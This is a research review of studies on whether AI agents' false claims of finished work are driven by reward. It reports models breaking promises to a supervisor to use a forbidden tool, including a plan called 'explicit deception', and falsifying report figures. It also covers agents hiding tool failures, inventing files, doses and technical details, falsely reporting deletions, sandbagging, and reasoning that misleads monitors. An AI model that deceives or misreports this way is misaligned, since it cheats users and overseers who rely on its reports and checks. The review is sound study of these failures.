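Early versions of the experiment had a problem: models could infer what other people wanted and act on that. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read documents about a European law that required a certain coding style. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns what its grader rewards might conclude that users want the same thing.

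Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a model on documents in which the grader and OpenAI's leadership want different things. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and the leadership wants honesty. The second copy's documents reverse these roles. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by using a certain file-editing tool, and required it to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

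The models were two checkpoints, or saved snapshots, from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3. The table gives the share of runs in which each copy broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

If the leadership's preferences had driven the model's behavior, it would have broken its promise more often in the second column, where the leadership preferred completion. The late checkpoint broke it less often there. Noise or honest optimism would not produce this result, because both copies had the same task, and the copy with better reason to think the leadership would accept a broken promise was the one that rarely broke it. The early checkpoint's gap was much smaller, which suggests that reinforcement learning increased the sensitivity to the grader.

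The late checkpoint also broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents. So learning that the grader rewards completion changed its behavior very little, while learning that the grader rewards honesty changed it a lot. The model may already have behaved as though completion were rewarded. The early checkpoint kept its promise more often after reading either set of documents, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty. This makes comparisons with the original models less reliable than comparisons between copies.

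In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled the leadership's rule against breaking commitments and reasoned that its grader probably ran unit tests. It called its plan "explicit deception", made the promise, and then used the tool without telling the user. This is motivated behaviour in the strong sense, although the researchers picked the transcript for its clarity.

In a second test, a model had to falsify figures in a regulatory report to succeed. The gap was again large for the late checkpoint and small for the early one.

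Later checkpoints might simply be better at absorbing documents. To check, Højmark and colleagues ran the experiment with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, on four checkpoints and 14 coding tests. As training progressed, the model increasingly favored the grader over users, the leadership and an invented European law. Results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, although better absorption should have affected those conflicts too.

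They also tried the method on models whose loyalties they knew. They trained one copy of an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each copy had been trained to please, but on three of four tests the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, supplied by Redwood Research, that had learned to cheat on coding tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted its coding style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. In Kimi K2.5, learning to cheat raised the shift from 2 points to 15.

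The experiments are weaker evidence about ordinary overclaiming. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so they are not the model OpenAI released, and they come from a single training run. Most of the tasks were short. Breaking a promise and falsifying a log also differ from telling a user that unfinished work is done, although all three involve a choice between honesty and apparent success.

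The method can also miss a motive. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking only if it represents the grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. An agent that learned through reward to end every message with "done" might do so regardless of what it had read about graders. Its errors would be motivated in the weak sense, but the experiment would not detect the motive. Detecting that kind of motive requires changing the reward itself.

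### Changing the reward during training

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B, on opposite rewards. One copy was rewarded for recommending a smaller payoff now and another for recommending a larger payoff later. In a second pair, one copy learned to prefer safe options and the other risky ones. The reward depended on the recommendation and the format of the answer, not on the quality of the reasoning.

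After each of ten rounds of training, Howe and Carroll gave every copy written principles that favoured the opposite of the choice training had rewarded. The copies followed the principles less and less, and increasingly twisted them to fit the rewarded choice. One copy, told to seek the greatest long-term benefit, recommended taking the money now and dismissed the larger payoff, saying "I may not even need it in a year".

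All the copies started as the same model, so a bias from before training cannot explain why they ended up favouring opposite answers, and neither can random error. The reward created the bias and determined its direction, which makes it motivated error in the weak sense.

As expected, the model chose what it had been rewarded for choosing. Its reasoning also changed, although nobody rewarded the reasoning. The second finding is more useful because researchers often read an agent's reasoning to judge whether an overclaim was sincere. If reward can bias the reasoning too, a sincere-looking explanation is weak evidence of honest error.

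Howe and Carroll found that such reasoning can mislead a reader. As training went on, another copy of Llama 3 8B, used as a monitor, approved more and more answers that it had correctly rejected before seeing the reasoning. A more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this mistake on at most two of about 60 answers.

The study has several weaknesses. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once and relied on a language model to rate how motivated the reasoning was, though its ratings on a five-point scale were within one point of a human's for 46 of 50 examples. In the main prompts, they also asked the model what it thought was right before taking it through the principles, which invites rationalisation. When they instead told the model to follow the principles, it complied more often and the trend was less smooth. None of the tasks involved reporting on completed work.

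An experiment in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) comes closer to separating a motive from honest bias. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a "confession", a separate report on whether its answer followed the instructions. Training rewarded the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault did not reduce the reward for the answer.

In one test, the model had to write text whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The researchers deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences, whatever their real length, and the judge often accepted these small overclaims. The same judge graded the model's confessions, but they became more accurate during training, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

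The same model therefore gave true or false accounts of its work depending on which earned reward. It was able to notice the problem, since in one example, before writing the text, it reasoned that the counts might not be exact.

The confession request also asks the model to go through every requirement, and a careful second look can reveal honest mistakes. But this difference was there throughout training, so, unlike reward, it does not easily explain why the labels became more misleading while the confessions became more accurate.

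Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why a judge that is easy to fool might still encourage honesty. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a fake solution, so faking has the higher expected reward. If the model then denies the fake in its confession, it may again have a 50% chance of fooling the judge. But it can easily point to the fake and explain how it works, so an honest confession should convince the judge more than half the time and earn more reward on average than a denial.

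This also means the confessions show that a model's account of its own work changes when its incentives change, not that the model has overcome them.

### Asking the agent whether it finished

Researchers can run an easier test on any agent by asking it directly whether the work is complete. In his Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt writes that when he asked "did you complete the full instructions?", the agent typically told him at once that it had not. In another case, an agent built a set of questions that accidentally gave away part of the answer. Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, and the agent showed him a neatly formatted sample without mentioning any problem. It immediately identified the flaw when he asked if there were any issues.

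An agent that believed it had finished should not change its answer in response to a plain question, unless the question prompts it to check its work for the first time or hints that something is wrong. Greenblatt noticed that asking an agent to look for issues could make it assume there was one. Once, an agent kept asking him where the issue was when there was none.

The test therefore needs a control. Researchers should ask the same question after tasks that the agent completed, and see how often it confesses to a failure that did not happen. OpenAI's confession research provides figures of this kind. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of that research by DeepLearning.AI, the results across five tests of whether the model made things up were:

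| | Model admitted making something up | Model did not admit it |
|---|---|---|
| It had made something up | 39.2% of answers | 2.9% |
| It had not | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model failed to admit about 7% of its fabrications and falsely confessed after about 21% of its sound answers. Its admissions were mostly informative. Someone who asked only about bad answers would have missed the false confessions.

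The errors also lean toward underclaiming, unlike most errors in this subject. If an unadmitted fabrication counts as an overclaim and a false confession as an underclaim, the model's criterion is about +0.33, compared with about −0.10 for an honest, well-informed model with the same success rate. Training on the reward may have made the model over-confess, because a judge can check one specific admission more easily than a claim that everything is fine. The request for a confession could also have had this effect by itself. Comparing the false confessions of trained and untrained versions of the model would help distinguish these explanations.

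OpenAI reports a lower error rate of 4.4% across all its tests. That appears to be the share of all answers in which the model broke the instructions and did not confess. If half of the answers broke the instructions, the model would have failed to confess 8.8% of its violations.

Most of these misses seem to have been honest. OpenAI found that the model usually failed to confess because the instructions were ambiguous or it had not realised it had made a mistake. This suggests testing an overclaim by asking the agent about it when an admission would earn reward. An agent that repeats the false claim is probably confused, while misjudgement is less likely if it drops the claim as soon as someone asks. A motive could then explain the original claim, but so could an honest habit of ending messages with a stock phrase, which this test does not rule out.

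Barak and colleagues found that training made a model more likely to state outright that it had broken an instruction and less likely to say it was unsure. The exception was a test in which the model could avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models by deliberately answering questions wrongly. In many of the apparent failures to confess, the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but did not explicitly say why. An agent may thus be honest about what it did and still leave out its motive, which is what the researchers most want to know.

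Some agents do not admit the failure either. A commenter on the Redwood Research essay pointed to a case in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had never started one part of a job. When the user asked why it was taking so long, the model made up technical details and said that checking on the work would delay it further. Such answers are hard to explain as stock phrases, but they may be rare in the released version, since the card's examples came from various snapshots of the model, some possibly unfinished.

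### Claims that the agent's own record contradicts

Agents sometimes report success after tool output shows that something failed. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving 11 models 200 simple tasks, such as answering a question from a file, and putting an obstacle in the way of each task. GPT-5 judged whether the agent's answer disclosed the problem. It counted an agent as honest if the agent gave any hint that it had guessed or used another source.

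| Obstacle | Average share of runs that hid it | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's file-reading tools were broken | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| The file did not contain the answer | 76.4% | 75.0% |
| The agent could read only a different file with a similar name | 53.6% | 42.5% |
| The agent had no tool to download the file | 72.0% | 72.5% |
| The file did not exist online | 60.7% | 0% |

When the file did not exist, agents hid the problem, and in 45% of runs they wrote a fake version and passed it off as the real one. In another case, an agent looking for a drug's dose printed "Dose found: None" and then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

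These models are now old, but newer ones do similar things. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes Gemini 3.1 Pro trying to clean up an email account. The model used up its query quota without deleting anything, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads.

The error messages were in the agent's own record, so unseen failures do not explain these reports. Ordinary optimism is also a poor explanation, because an agent may reasonably hope that a plausible patch works, but it has no such reason to think it read a file that its tools failed to open.

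Inattention is still a possible explanation. Guo and colleagues point out that tool failures often appear as brief messages in the middle of a long record, and that agents may treat them as minor glitches. They also think that training rewards answers that look helpful and complete, and that these two causes can produce the behaviour without any aim to deceive. The training reward would still be a motive in the weak sense.

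Many of the tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left no obvious place to report a failure. Removing this requirement reduced the share of hidden failures in all three models tested, from 87.5% to 47.5%, from 95% to 72.5%, and from 87.5% to 52.5%. Much of the effect therefore came from the answer format. The failures that remained hidden are stronger evidence of a motive, because the agents were free to mention them.

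Explicitly telling agents not to guess and to report any problems also lowered the rates for the same models, from between 64% and 83% to between 25% and 50%. Perhaps the agents had not understood that the user wanted to hear about problems, which would be an honest mistake. But a motivated agent might also become more honest once the instructions made clear that hiding a problem counted as a failure.

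None of the jobs could succeed as written, so the experiment could not produce an underclaim. Testing for underclaims would require a matching set of jobs with working tools.

OpenAI's remedy for deception is to reward models for honestly admitting failure on impossible tasks. Guo and colleagues think OpenAI's measures against deception probably explain why GPT-5 never hid the problem when a file did not exist. But in an otherwise nearly identical task, GPT-5 hid its lack of a download tool in 72.5% of runs.

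If the training did produce the perfect score, then reward influenced the reports, as the motivated explanation predicts. But the training may have taught GPT-5 to recognise one kind of impossible task, which requires no change of motive. Comparing GPT-5 with a copy that never had this training would help separate these possibilities, especially on tasks where both had clearly noticed the failure. The misleading file reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models suggest that the training's effect did not generalise very far.

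### Looking for the failure inside the model

An agent's record shows what information the agent received, but not how it interpreted that information. Researchers can sometimes learn more by training a probe, a simple program that reads a particular property from a model's internal activity. The ideal probe would detect whether a model represents its task as failed when it tells the user that the task succeeded. A clear positive result would rule out honest noise and optimism as explanations for that claim, and would be good evidence of motivated error in the strong sense.

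Existing work shows that models hold relevant information that they leave out of their written reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin studied models that follow hints in multiple-choice questions, keeping only the cases in which the reasoning never mentioned the hint. They trained probes on the model's internal activity at the end of its reasoning to recover which answer the hint had favoured, and used the same activity to try to detect whether the hint was driving the model's answer.

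Højmark and colleagues summarise findings from Anthropic's system cards on whether its models keep track of their graders. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Probes also showed that Claude Fable 5 represented tasks differently depending on how easy they were to cheat on, and the difference grew during training.

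A probe can pick up information that a model never uses, so these signals alone do not establish a cause. Anthropic also suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and reduced the reward it earned in training. This test follows the same logic as changing the model's beliefs with documents, but it acts directly on the representation and can reveal an influence that never appears in the model's output.

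Noise does not explain why suppressing a representation of the grader would lower a model's reward. But the findings concern behaviour in training, so they don't show what happens when an agent tells a user that a job is done. The model could know that a grader exists and still be sincerely wrong about the job. To test whether the grader representation affects these reports, researchers could suppress it while an agent writes its final report on a fixed piece of work, then check whether the agent overclaims less often and underclaims more often.

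Finding no internal signal of failure would be harder to interpret. The probe might be poor, or the agent might sincerely believe it succeeded. Reward could have produced that belief, so an honest-looking internal state would rule out motive in the strong sense but not in the weak one.

### What a skew that follows reward would mean

People who think an agent's errors follow reward still disagree about how to describe this pattern. Greenblatt calls it misalignment, but he does not think the agents have a coherent hidden goal or intend to sabotage anyone's work. He suspects a mix of "subconscious" drives and rules of thumb that scored well in training, aided by motivated reasoning. He thinks the main cause is that graders cannot reliably judge difficult work, so they reward work that looks good.

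One reader of the essay agreed that the problem lies in learned heuristics and found this much less alarming than a model planning to deceive its overseers. In that reader's view, current models do not strategically cover up their mistakes and generally admit them when asked. Another commenter thought Greenblatt was too generous, since everything he described was consistent with agents doing their best at whatever training would have rewarded.

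Højmark and colleagues' results support the second commenter for the late o3 checkpoint, whose behavior depended strongly on its beliefs about its grader. A bundle of fixed habits should not change so much when a model learns something new about what its grader rewards. But the results are weak evidence about the Claude models Greenblatt used, which a different company trained in a different way.

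Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation are failures that do not require intent. In specification gaming, flawed grading lets a system satisfy the measure its developers chose without doing what they wanted, for example by earning a good grade for a report that only looks complete. In goal misgeneralisation, which can occur even when every grade was fair, a system learns a goal that worked in training and pursues it where it no longer fits. The standard example, which Højmark and colleagues mention, is a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right when its developers wanted it to collect a coin. An agent that learned to finish with a confident summary from tasks it usually completed would be similar.

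Smyth and colleagues gave their agents no pressure or instruction to lie, and they checked reports only against the agent's own record, without judging intent. This makes their counts easier to defend, but the counts cannot be used to distinguish a trained motive from carelessness.

The rival view is that these agents are mostly not good enough at the work. Greenblatt gives agents tasks near the limit of their ability, where they are likely to fail and to misjudge the result. He found that Claude Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete much less often than Opus 4.5. He credits most of the improvement to a larger context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once, which grew from 200,000 to a million tokens (word fragments). If a larger window removes much of the problem, the smaller window is a natural explanation for it.

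Other evidence also points to honest error. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, plain instructions to report problems removed about half of the hidden failures, as one would expect if agents had misunderstood what users wanted. OpenAI found that most of the faults its model failed to confess came from honest confusion. A commenter also warned against judging a model by the number of its mistakes. Nobody would call a hundred new employees dishonest for each making the same beginner's mistake once, and separate runs of a model may be more like them than like one employee who never learns.

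Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, argued in the same discussion that in AI systems that do safety research, lack of ability may turn out to be a more serious danger than lack of effort. People can see when an agent isn't trying, because it fails to try on easy tasks too. An agent that tries hard but makes innocent mistakes may produce work that looks right to both its users and itself. Making this honest optimist more truthful would not help, because it already believes what it reports.

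Lack of capability explains why an agent fails at a task, but not why it so often reports the failure as a success. Optimism, a stopping rule, or a failure that nobody could see could explain those reports. None of these explains why an agent would state that there is no result and then supply one, or why a model would become more truthful when only the reward has changed.

Even the evidence about memory is ambiguous. Greenblatt noticed that Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before its context window ran out. He suggests that running out may have reduced the model's reward during training, so it learned to stop beforehand without saying why. If so, the larger window delayed the behaviour without removing its cause. When a commenter asked why such sloppy agents would not also bungle a takeover attempt, Greenblatt replied that it depended on whether the sloppiness came from incompetence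 or misalignment, and that current systems were "somewhere in between".

If models overclaim because they lack ability, overclaiming should decline as they improve, even on tasks that are hard for people to check. If they overclaim because training rewards work that looks good, it should decline mainly where graders can tell good work from work that only looks good. In April 2026 Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, comparing tasks equally close to the limits of the models available at each time. But he thought similar problems were very likely to persist on work that even experts find difficult to judge.
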